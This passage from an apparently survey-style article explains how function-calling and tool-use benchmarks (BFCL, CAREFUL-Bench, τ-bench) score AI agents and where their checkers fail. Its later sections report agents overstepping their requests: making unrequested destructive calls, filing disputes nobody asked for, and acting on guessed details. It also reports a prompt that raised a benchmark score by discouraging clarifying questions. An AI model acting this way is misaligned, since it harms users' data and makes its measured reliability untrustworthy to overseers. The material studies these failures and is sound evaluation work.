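B  search_flights(origin="Lisbon", destination="NYC",
                  date="2027-03-12", passengers="2")     fails on type

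C  search_flights(origin="Lisbon", destination="New York, NY",
                  date="2027-03-12", passengers=2)       fails on value
```

Call B puts the 2 in quotation marks, which makes it text instead of a whole number. Some services would convert it and others would return an error, so marking the call wrong is defensible. Call C names the right city in a form the reference's writer didn't think of. The model gets no credit for the three correct arguments.

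In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) found a real case like call C. One BFCL item asks about humidity in Miami and accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. When they reworded the request to mention "Miami,FL", models sent "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong, even though this correctly names the city and the accepted answer "FL" names only the state.

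Nine models scored between 90.5% and 97.5% on 200 single-turn requests, but between 76.5% and 85.0% after the requests were reworded without changing their meaning. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values, so most of the drop came from the checker, not from models misunderstanding the requests.

Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, used both BFCL's checker and one they wrote themselves to score the same GPT-5.3-chat responses to 2,351 single-turn requests. BFCL's checker accepted 84.1% of the responses and theirs accepted 86.7%. BFCL's checker rejected 67 responses that theirs accepted, about 18% of all its rejections, and accepted six that theirs rejected.

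Some of the rejected calls listed items in a different order from the reference, even though the order didn't matter. Others left out an argument whose default value was already correct, or wrote the same timestamp differently. Like *UniToolCall*, the new checker accepts some strings that are only similar to the reference, so it too could pass a wrong call.

BFCL's checker does far worse on data it was not designed for. On xLAM-60K, a collection of 60,000 requests, the same model scored 17.4% with BFCL's checker and 82.3% with the new one. Anyone who uses BFCL's checker to test their own functions should read a sample of the rejected calls before trusting the score.

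### The single-turn categories

BFCL groups its single-turn requests by what the model has to do. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark with the EvalScope toolkit, gives the number of items in each category:

| Category | What the model must do | Expert-curated items | User-contributed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Fill in the one function on offer | 550 | 258 |
| Multiple | Pick the right function from several | 200 | 1,053 |
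| Parallel | Call one function several times | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel-multiple | Pick several functions and call each as needed | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | Make no call, because no function fits | 240 | 884 |

BFCL labels items "live" if users contributed them and "non-live" otherwise. The checker still compares live calls with a reference and does not run them. Live prompts are closer to what people type, but the live parallel category has only 16 items, so one mistake changes its score by more than six points.

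NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation* gives the example of a parallel request for the weather in San Francisco and New York. The right response is two calls to the same function. The number of calls must match the reference exactly, and one wrong call fails the whole response.

This rule reveals when a model makes the wrong number of calls, which simple requests can't do. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compared models trained on different collections of tool calls. The model trained on the ToolACE collection made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of parallel-multiple items. An average over all categories would largely hide this.

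The averaging also gives some items more influence than others. The simple category has 400 items in Python, 100 in Java and 50 in JavaScript, and EvalScope's sample results show that the three languages count equally. One JavaScript item therefore affects the non-live score eight times as much as one Python item.

### Running the call

The first version of BFCL also ran some of the calls and checked what came back. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* gives an example from this part of the test. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks how likely it is to roll exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference is:

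```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

A model could also calculate the probability of exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes, with k=15 and p=0.4. Both calls return about 0.0013, so a check that compares results would accept either one, but a check that compares arguments would reject the second.

Running the calls makes a test less dependent on the tester thinking of every valid answer, but it isn't always practical. For example, testing a booking function this way could buy Ana a real plane ticket. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues ruled out running calls because their data covered thousands of functions, many of them private.

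A tester also can't store the right answer when results change, as the forecast for Oslo does from day to day. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes checking whether web services returned a valid response with the right structure. A forecast for the wrong city could pass such a check.

EvalScope's list of categories for the current version of BFCL includes none that score single calls by their results. BFCL still runs calls in its multi-turn categories, where it uses simulated services and checks their resulting state.

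### Deciding whether to call

One irrelevance item is a request for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function calculates body mass index. That function also takes a height, so a model might call it by mistake.

The checker only checks that the model made no function call. A model passes if it answers "25 square metres", explains that it has no suitable function, or invents a wrong area. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that a model that doesn't respond at all can also do well here.

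Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a test that also considers what the model does instead of calling. They took requests from BFCL's live categories, kept those that really needed a tool, and made up to three versions of each. For Ana's flight search, the versions would be:

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, with all the details | Make the call |
| The date is missing | Ask for the date |
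| Ana asks about something related that the function can't do, such as a refund | Say that it can't help |

The fourth type of response, answering directly, is always wrong in this test because the model lacks the information to answer without a tool. For open models, the test measures which of four written responses the model assigns the highest probability. For closed models, GPT-4 Turbo classifies the model's response as one of the four types.

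GPT-4o chose the right type of response for 61.3% of a sample of 300 When2Call questions, and scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance items. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on When2Call, with 64.3%, but scored only 35.6% on the irrelevance items, so the two tests measure different skills. The scores are mainly useful for this comparison, because the models date from 2024 and Ross and colleagues estimated that 6% to 8% of their questions and answers had quality problems.

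Teaching a model when not to call a function can make it too cautious. Ross and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on examples of the right response, and its When2Call score rose from 49.1% to 68.2%, but its accuracy on BFCL's live calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training on pairs of right and wrong responses produced higher scores on both, 70.0% on When2Call and 62.5% on the live calls.

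When2Call leaves out requests where a tool would help but isn't essential, such as arithmetic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) covers these with When2Tool, which sorts tasks by how well models do without tools. The main risk is an unnecessary call on easy tasks, and on hard tasks that the model overestimates what it can do alone.

A model's decision to call a function can also depend on wording that should make no difference. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B switched between calling and not calling on up to 85% of questions about graphs when the prompt's wording changed. Mistral Small 24B switched on 38% of them, but its overall call rate varied by only six percentage points because the switches mostly cancelled out. A stable call rate is therefore poor evidence that a model makes the same decision on each question when the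 wording changes.

### A large catalogue of live tools

Unlike BFCL, ToolBench, which Qin, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses ChatGPT to judge whether a model succeeded. Its web services came from a public marketplace, and there were too many to write a reference for every useful combination. Its main score, the pass rate, is the share of instructions that a model completes within a limited number of steps.

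The services were real, so they could change, fail or disappear. A model's pass rate could fall between two runs even if the model had not changed. StableToolBench, published in 2024, dealt with this by replacing the services with stored and simulated responses.

Newer tests that combine live tools with a judge model can give unstable scores. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the same model 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The model's behaviour varied between runs, and the judge generated new criteria each time. With BFCL's single calls, only the model's output can vary between runs.

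### From version 1 to version 4

BFCL was public by March 2024. That month, Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the only non-proprietary model in the top ten was Gorilla, from the Berkeley project of the same name that built the benchmark. Version 1 scored about 2,000 items by matching calls to a reference, running them, or checking that the model made none. Version 2 added live prompts, and version 3 added multi-turn tasks. The project announced version 4 on 17 July 2025, with new tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

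Version 4 combines five scores into one:

```
overall = 40% agentic (web search and memory)
        + 30% multi-turn
        + 10% live
        + 10% non-live
        + 10% hallucination (the irrelevance items)
```

Single-turn function calls and irrelevance items together make up only 30% of the total. Two invented models show how much this matters:

| Part of the test | Weight | Model A | Model B |
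|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 40 | 50 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 50 | 60 |
| Live | 10% | 88 | 75 |
| Non-live | 10% | 92 | 80 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 90 | 80 |
| **Overall** | | **58.0** | **61.5** |

Model B ranks higher even though it scores at least ten points lower than model A on every single-turn part. With equal weights, A would lead by 72 to 69. A travel company that only needs a model to turn complete requests into flight searches should choose A, despite its lower overall score.

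The weights also prevent direct comparison of overall scores from different versions. Scores from incomplete runs can mislead too, because the summary scores count any untested category as zero, according to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation for the official software. A model that answered every single-turn item correctly and skipped the rest would get 30% overall.

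### Sensitivity to format

BFCL can present functions to a model in two ways. In native mode, the tester sends the schemas through the model's own function-calling interface, which uses a call format set by the model's developer. In prompt mode, the tester puts the schemas into the prompt and explains how to write a call. The model could then write Ana's flight search as a line of Python, as JSON or in some other notation.

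The format sensitivity test varies these instructions while keeping the tasks the same, and measures how much accuracy changes. If a model gets 85% of calls right in Python but 60% in JSON, a developer who needs JSON can't rely on the higher score.

BFCL reports format sensitivity separately and leaves it out of the overall score. This is reasonable because sensitivity is a difference between scores rather than a share of tasks completed, so a model that failed every task in every format would show none. Models tested in native mode also have no comparable result, because the tester can't choose their format.

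### How high the scores are now

The available single-turn scores come from different people and different sets of items:

| Date | Who ran the test | Model | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The developers of GLM-4 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Calls scored by matching | 59.3% |
| April 2025 | Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor at IBM | Nine models | 200 single-turn requests | 90.5–97.5% |
| May 2026 | Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues at Microsoft and Stanford | GPT-5.3-chat | 2,351 single-turn requests | 84.1% |

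The first score is from *ChatGLM* (2024). None of the three scores comes from BFCL's official leaderboard, and some of the testers had a stake in the results. GLM-4's developers were measuring a competitor's model, and one of IBM's own models was among the nine. The 2026 score is for a larger set that includes the live prompts, so the fact that it is lower doesn't mean that models got worse.

By early 2025, models were scoring near the maximum on some single-turn items, and Ross and colleagues wrote that year that the irrelevance category was beginning to saturate. GPT-5.3-chat's result on the full set leaves more room for improvement, though newer models may have closed some of the gap.

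The conditions are also easier than in many real applications. The 200 requests came with an average of 2.7 functions to choose from. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor raised this to 5.6 by adding related functions, scores fell to between 87.0% and 96.5%. For example, a model asked for Manchester United's ranking might fetch the whole league table instead of the team's position. Speech makes the task harder still. In *BFCL Audio*, a spoken version with about 6,200 tasks, background noise reduced even the best system's performance by about 10%.

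Small differences between leading models mean little at this level. Replacing the checker raised GPT-5.3-chat's score by 2.6 points, more than many of the gaps a developer might want to interpret. Results also vary between runs. When Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues ran an earlier group of models 20 times on their tool-calling data, 10% to 22% of each model's outcomes changed at least once.

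## Scripted conversations checked by their final state

A tester who checks function calls over several turns has to decide what happens after a mistake. Suppose Ana asks for a flight on Friday, the model books Thursday, and then she asks it to add a bag. The tester can give the model a corrected history, in which it booked Friday, and check only how it adds the bag. Or the tester can leave the wrong booking in place and continue the conversation.

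### Recorded histories and free-running tests

In a recorded-history test, the model starts each turn from a correct history. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had annotators write 314 dialogues containing 753 calls to 73 working tools. The model receives the dialogue and the calls so far, and the tester compares the model's next call with the annotated one. Two calls match if they make the same database queries or changes and return the same results, so the model isn't penalized for harmless differences in wording.

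*ToolDial* (Shim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,111 longer dialogues written by GPT-4o, with about 4.5 user messages each. In some of them, the user can't supply a detail and the assistant has to find it with another tool. One task is to name the function the assistant is preparing to call and the argument values it has collected. When the correct answers for earlier turns were removed from the history, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.8% for GPT-4o and from 53.4% to 24.5% for Llama 3 8B, but rose from 58.8% to 67.7% for GPT-4o mini. The earlier messages were the recorded ones in both conditions, so the models never had to deal with their own mistakes.

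Single-turn scores can make a model look much more reliable than it is over a conversation. A version of Llama 3 8B that Shim and colleagues trained on their data handled 77.1% of user messages correctly, but got every turn right in only 28.3% of dialogues. If errors were independent, the result would be about the same, at 31% for dialogues averaging 4.5 user messages.

In a free-running test, the model continues from the results of its earlier calls. This is closer to real use, but one early mistake can fail the whole conversation and hide how well the model would have handled the rest. BFCL's multi-turn test is free-running and passes a conversation only if every turn passes. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues also scored its turns one at a time, each from the correct state and history, so that a mistake could not affect later turns or be repaired in them.

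### BFCL's multi-turn test

The test makes up 30% of BFCL's overall score and has four versions of 200 conversations each. The model works with eight simulated services for files, messages, social media, support tickets, share trading, travel, arithmetic and car controls. BFCL's designers wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the next message is the same whatever the model does.

| Version | What the model faces |
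|---|---|
| Base | The user gives every detail and all the functions are available |
| Missing function | A function the model needs is absent for one turn |
| Missing parameter | The user leaves out a necessary detail in one message |
| Long context | The same tasks as base, with much more material to read |

In the two "missing" versions, the user's next message supplies what was missing. In an example from *RODS* (2026), which generates training conversations modelled on BFCL's, the user asks for a new folder called "docs" while the function for making folders is unavailable. The next message restores the function, and the model should then create the folder.

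### One conversation through the checker

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code and describe how it works. For each conversation, the checker sets up two identical copies of the services. It then goes through the turns in order:

1. It runs the model's calls on one copy and the reference calls on the other.
2. It compares the public data in the two copies, which must be the same.
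3. It checks that every result the reference calls returned is among the results the model has received so far, in any order.

A turn also fails if the reference contains a call and the model made none.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) prints part of a BFCL conversation that begins with two files, final_report.pdf and previous_report.pdf, in a folder called "document". The user asks the model to move the final report into a new folder called "temp" inside "document". An agent made these calls:

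```
cd(folder="document")              returns: now in "document"
mkdir(dir_name="temp")             returns: None
mv(source="final_report.pdf",
   destination="temp")             returns: 'final_report.pdf' moved

to 'temp/final_report.pdf'
```

If the reference consists of the same three calls, the checker would treat other ways of handling the request as follows:

| What the model does | Result | Reason |
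|---|---|---|
| Makes the three calls, then deletes the previous report and writes it again with the same text | Pass | The final data match |
| Makes the three calls, then changes into "temp" | Pass | The current folder is private data, which the checker ignores |
| Copies the report into "temp" and deletes the original | Fail | The final data match, but the result of the move is missing |
| Asks "Shall I move it now?" | Fail | The model made no call |

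Extra calls are therefore not penalized as long as the final data are correct, even if one of them briefly deletes a file the user never mentioned. The wrong current folder matters only if a later turn depends on it. If the user next asks what is in "document", the model may list "temp" instead and fail, but if the conversation moves on to share prices, the error goes undetected. The model that asks for permission fails immediately because the user's next message is already written and doesn't give it.

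The third condition also makes the checker reject some valid work. Experts who read the full records of 200 BFCL tasks for Vaghasiya and colleagues disagreed with the official verdict on 40. Some failures for mismatched data were real omissions, while others were caused by punctuation or irrelevant fields. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) describe a model that failed for reporting a tyre pressure as "32.0 PSI" instead of "32 PSI". They also found faulty or disputed references in 31 of the 800 multi-turn items. There may be more, because they picked most of their candidates from items that all the strong models had failed.

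### When information is missing

In the missing-function and missing-parameter versions, the model is supposed to ask for what it needs. Liu and Han found that the checker skips the turns where the model should ask. The reference contains no calls for these turns, so the checker has nothing to compare. Kovalenko and Redchych, by contrast, describe them as rewarding a model that asks. BFCL's developers added a check of these turns in October 2024, but removed it eight days later and chose to test whether the model performs correctly once it has the information.

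A model that guesses missing information can pass or fail depending on what happens after the guess. In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and the next message supplies Apple's symbol, AAPL. Qwen3.6-27B guessed AAPL and placed the order immediately. When the symbol arrived, it had nothing left to do, so it made no call and failed. GPT-5.4, under a prompt that told it to act without asking, also guessed and tried to buy "PROM". The trading service rejected the symbol, which left the data unchanged, and GPT-5.4 went on to pass.

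Liu and Han measured the decision to ask by pairing each incomplete request with its complete version in base. They kept 223 pairs in which the complete request calls for an action that changes data, such as placing an order. A model should attempt the action when the request is complete and hold back when it isn't. The score is the average of how often it does each, so a model that always acts or never acts gets 50%.

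| Model | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Average | BFCL score on the incomplete items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the best average of seven models, but five others were within five points of it, so this is weak evidence that it decides best. The comparison with official BFCL scores is more informative. Qwen3.6-27B leads GPT-5.4 by 26 points on the official score, even though it acts on incomplete requests about twice as often. Part of GPT-5.4's low official score is deserved, because it sometimes stopped making calls in later turns or repeated a question the user had already answered.

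When Liu and Han prompted GPT-5.4 to act rather than ask questions or refuse, its BFCL score rose by 13.5 points on the missing-parameter version and 16 on the missing-function version. Its decisions about when to act hardly improved (up 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +4.8), because it acted more often on complete and incomplete requests alike. It had previously abandoned about 55% of the newly passing conversations partway through. The prompt therefore fixed a real fault, but a developer could also raise a model's BFCL score by discouraging the questions these two versions were designed to elicit.

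*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) also compares what a model does in each turn with what it should do, and finds missed and unwarranted calls that the state check doesn't detect. It treats these errors as a weakness in the models, whereas Liu and Han blame the scoring. Both explanations can be true, since models do guess and BFCL doesn't directly penalize guessing.

### Counting destructive calls

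The base version has no missing information, but many of its requests have consequences that are hard to undo. CAREFUL-Bench uses the records of ordinary BFCL runs to add a second score for how a model handles these requests.

Kovalenko and Redchych labeled the 128 functions in BFCL's simulators by running each one and comparing the data before and after. They found that 79 only read data and 49 change it. They also recorded whether repeating a change has any further effect. For example, deleting a file twice is harmless because the second attempt fails, but sending a message twice delivers two messages.

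Deciding whether a change is destructive takes judgment. The definition covers calls that delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. The two researchers and two Claude models labelled the functions separately and agreed fairly well (Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for the 49 functions that change data). A function counted as destructive if at least one of the four labelled it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions.

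By this definition, the reference takes destructive action in 322 of the 734 turns in base, and the user confirms none of these actions first. The number depends on how broad the definition is. Moving a file and pressing a car's brake pedal both count, although only one annotator thought they should.

The scorer replays each conversation and checks for destructive calls beyond those in the reference for that turn. A conversation succeeds "under effect safety" if it passes BFCL's checker, contains no extra destructive calls, and doesn't repeat a change that has a further effect the second time.

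| Model | Base: BFCL | Base: effect safety | All four versions: BFCL | All four versions: effect safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 68.5% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 41.4% | 36.1% |

On the base version, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 48 extra destructive calls, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 17 and took the lead. Sonnet's lead over xLAM-2-3B there is half a point, or one conversation out of 200, but its lead across all four versions is clearer. The xLAM models' scores fell most when a function was missing, because they often called a different destructive function instead.

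An extra call can count as destructive without doing any harm, such as pressing the brake pedal a second time. But Llama-xLAM lost between 14.0 and 14.5 points on base under each annotator's definition, so the borderline functions don't explain the loss. The new score also left the order of the 11 open models almost unchanged. Kovalenko and Redchych had only $100 to spend on commercial models, so the comparison leaves out the strongest current ones.

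They also tried adding the labels to the function descriptions to show which calls delete or overwrite something. This made no measurable difference for any of the eight models they tested, although they didn't instruct the models to use the labels.

### A scripted user who answers

Kovalenko and Redchych then changed the test so that a model could ask a question and get a reply within the same turn. The user is still a program with fixed rules. If the model proposes a destructive action that the reference contains, the program answers yes. If the model proposes only destructive actions that the reference doesn't contain, the program answers no and repeats the request. If the model asks a clarifying question, the program only repeats the request. The program checks only which function the model proposes, so it would also approve deleting the wrong file if the task involved deleting another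 one.

Claude Haiku 5.5 improved from 49.1% to 53.5% across the four versions. It passed 84 conversations that it had failed before and failed 49 that it had passed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 in a paired test). The gain came mainly from the 101 conversations in which the user answered at least once, where passes rose from 11 to 29.

No other model clearly improved. The xLAM models asked almost no questions, so the user had little to answer. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers but did not improve overall, because it often failed to act on them. Of the 38 times the user said yes, it made the approved call 11 times and made no call 15 times.

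Even Haiku mostly asked for clarification, not permission. Only 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls (3.8%) came after a yes in the same turn. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, Haiku completed six with every such call confirmed. Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and Sonnet, which was tested only on the 178 in base, completed none. These models asked permission so rarely that BFCL's penalty for asking had little effect on their scores.

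The penalty matters more to developers who want their models to ask. In an earlier paper, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to confirm before making destructive calls, which lowered its score on BFCL's multi-turn test by about 1.5 points.

### When users would want to be asked

None of these studies asked users whether they wanted to confirm such calls, so the 322 unconfirmed turns should not all be counted as mistakes. Most BFCL requests specify every value, so the user has in effect already given permission and has little need for another question. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle in training, where asking for details is the preferred behaviour when the request is incomplete and the rejected one when it is complete.

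But a complete request can still have a consequence the user didn't expect. If Ana asks for the cheapest nonstop on Friday and that fare is non-refundable, she may, like many travelers, want to know before the model pays. Under BFCL's rule, stopping to tell her counts as a failure, just like asking a pointless question or doing nothing. A travel company that chose its booking assistant by this score could end up with one its customers trust less. τ-bench avoids the ambiguity by specifying in the company's policy when the model must ask for confirmation.

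BFCL's rule still has good reasons behind it. A fixed script gives every model the same conversation, and the checker needs no judge model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same record, unlike the judge in LiveMCPBench. BFCL's results still vary somewhat because the models' outputs vary. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared runs of the same open model under conditions that made no real difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed.

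A fixed checker also makes the test easier to correct. Because BFCL records every call and anyone can replay them, both CAREFUL-Bench and Liu and Han's paired score can be applied to existing runs. A company that cares about unrequested deletions or rash guesses can report those scores next to the official one without running the model again. Crediting a useful question requires more than rescoring, because the user has to be able to answer it.

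## Tool use with a simulated user

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and can answer the assistant's questions. Yao and colleagues built the test at Sierra, which makes customer service agents. Sierra has since released two larger versions, τ²-bench and τ³-bench. An agent here is the model under test plus the code that runs it.

### One task from start to finish

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, print the instructions for a simulated shopper called Ivan Hernandez, which the agent never sees:

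- Ask when order W4284542 will arrive.
- If it has not shipped, ask to cancel the air purifier in it.
- If the agent can't cancel only the purifier, ask to cancel the whole order, with the refund on a gift card.
- If the refund can't go to a gift card, don't cancel anything.

The agent has a policy document and 13 tools for reading and changing a shop database with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Suppose that Ivan's order is still pending and that he paid by credit card. The conversation should then go like this:

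1. Ivan asks about delivery. The policy requires the agent to identify him by email address, or by name and postcode. He doesn't remember his email address, so the agent has to ask for the other two.
2. The agent looks up the order and tells him that it hasn't shipped.
3. He asks to cancel the purifier. The policy allows changes to a pending order's address, payment method or product options, but no others, so the agent refuses.
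4. He asks to cancel everything and get the refund on a gift card. Under the policy, refunds go back to the original payment method, so the agent says that this isn't possible.
5. Ivan keeps his order, and the simulated user writes a marker that ends the conversation.

A program then compares the database with the expected one, in which Ivan's order is unchanged. An agent that cancelled the order fails, even if its messages were polite. If the agent also had to tell the customer something, such as a price, the program searches the agent's messages for it.

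Other tasks require a change to the database. In one airline task, Sophia Silva wants to book the same flight she took on 10 May, with a second seat for Kevin Smith only if the total is no more than $500. The correct database contains one new reservation, but the agent has to look up the price to know whether that reservation should have one passenger or two.

### Succeeding every time

The simulated user's wording and the agent's replies vary from run to run, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. A shop with thousands of customers like Ivan needs an agent that handles the request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks.

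If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.32. That shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, while the formula is right on average. With exactly four runs per task, pass^4 is simply the share of tasks that the agent passed all four times.

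Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^4:

| | Success rate, task 1 | Success rate, task 2 | Average (pass^1) | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | (0.32 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.32 |
| Agent B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | (1 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.53 |

Agent B is the better choice for a company that can send the second kind of request to a person, because Agent A is unreliable on everything. Pass@k, a similar-looking measure, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. It reverses the ranking here, with A scoring 0.996 on pass@4 and B scoring 0.97. Pass@k makes sense when someone can pick the best of several attempts, which isn't possible for Ivan's request because his order can only be cancelled once.

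In an example from AISBench's guide to τ²-bench, an agent scored 46% at pass^1 on ten airline tasks and 30% at pass^5, because three of the ten tasks succeeded in all five runs. If every task had the same 46% chance of success, pass^5 would be only 2%. On 23 retail tasks, the score fell from 32% at pass^1 to 4% at pass^5, which is one task.

### A customer who also has tools

In the original test, only the agent can change anything, but in technical support the customer often has to do part of the work. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has 30 tools for checking and changing the settings of a simulated phone.

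In one telecom task, a simulated user named John Smith reports that his phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, a program has turned on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card. The agent can look up John's account but can't touch his phone. When the agent asks him to check the connection, John calls a tool and reports that airplane mode is on. He turns it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card and put it back in. The task succeeds if the phone is connected at the end.

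Each fault comes with functions that create it, repair it and check the repair, so a program can combine faults into new tasks and verify that they can be solved. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and used 114 of them. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks.

When the agent had a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools, including those on the customer's phone, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 points higher than with the simulated user, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Guiding someone else is therefore a large part of the difficulty, though mistakes by the simulated user account for some of the gap.

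Barres and colleagues had people count the simulated user's errors in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. Critical errors are those that prevent the agent from succeeding.

| Domain | Conversations with any user error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

The simulated telecom user probably makes fewer errors because it reads the phone's state from a tool instead of working everything out from written instructions. With a 13% rate of critical user errors, even a perfect airline agent would score about 87%. If the errors fell at random, its pass^4 would be about 57%, so some of the apparent unreliability in agents comes from the simulated user. These rates apply to GPT-4.1 as the user, and later studies have compared simulated users with real people.

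The simulated customer's persona also affects agents' scores. Agents tended to do better with an office administrator who was used to phones than with a retired librarian who found them overwhelming. When the instructions gave no persona, scores were about as low as with the librarian, or lower.

### Documents, speech and corrected tasks

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. Its new banking domain, described in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), replaces the short policy with 698 documents totalling about 195,000 tokens, in which the agent must find the rules for itself. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls on average, and some of the tools appear only in the documents.

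For example, a customer may dispute a card payment and also ask for a higher credit limit. The agent has to find both policies, notice that they affect each other, carry out the steps in the right order, and refuse a later request that breaks the rules. A mistake in any of these tasks leaves wrong data in the bank's database.

When the test was released, GPT-5.2 scored best, with 25.5% at pass^1 and 9.3% at pass^4. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best pass^1 to only about 40%, so finding the documents was not the main obstacle.

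The voice version, *τ-Voice*, lets the user and the agent speak at the same time. The simulated caller may have an accent, interrupt, or call from a noisy café over a poor connection. In Sierra's launch results, voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Text models completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a name or an email address and could not identify the caller.

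τ³-bench also includes more than 75 corrections to existing tasks. Sierra's repository lists wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions, impossible requirements and missing directions for what the customer should do if a request fails. Many of the corrections are based on work at Amazon by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*.

Cuadron and colleagues also examined which mistakes make an agent fail. In the airline domain, each additional departure from the reference in actions that change data cut the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. For an agent with an even chance of success, that would lower the chance to between 31% and 7%. In retail, the odds fell by 87% to 96%.

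Agents often do more than the customer asked. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), Qwen3-235B made wrong changes in 54 of 100 airline conversations, and in 35 of those the only errors were extra changes. Sierra saw the same problem in banking, where some models correctly replaced a customer's card and then filed a fraud dispute nobody had requested.

### Recent scores

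GPT-5.5 later raised the best banking score to 37.4% at pass^1 and 20.6% at pass^4, a result that ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) dates to May 2026. GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2, but it targeted them better and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Sierra had standardized the search tools since the launch, so the 12-point rise may not be due entirely to the model.

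The older domains leave less room for improvement. Sierra reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on airline, retail and telecom tasks, and AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, marks τ²-bench as saturated. Steel, a site that collects scores from other sources, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.3% on a corrected set of airline tasks. The same model scored 76.7% through Google's cloud service and 74.7% through Microsoft's. These are single runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

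| Version and domain | Agent | pass^1 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³, banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | March 2026 |
| τ³, banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | May 2026 |
| τ³, voice, realistic audio | Best of three voice agents | 38% | March 2026 |
| Corrected airline tasks, release not given | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.3% | Undated |

The leading companies have released stronger models since May, so the best banking score is probably higher now.

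### An agent that does nothing

In Ivan's task, the correct final database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that never replied to him would pass the database check. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the original τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

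The airline domain includes many requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a database check can't distinguish a refusal from silence. An agent that scores 56% has passed 28 of the 50 tasks, and as many as 19 of those could be tasks that a silent agent also passed. The test should still include these requests, because real customers make them, but it should also check that the agent explained its refusal.

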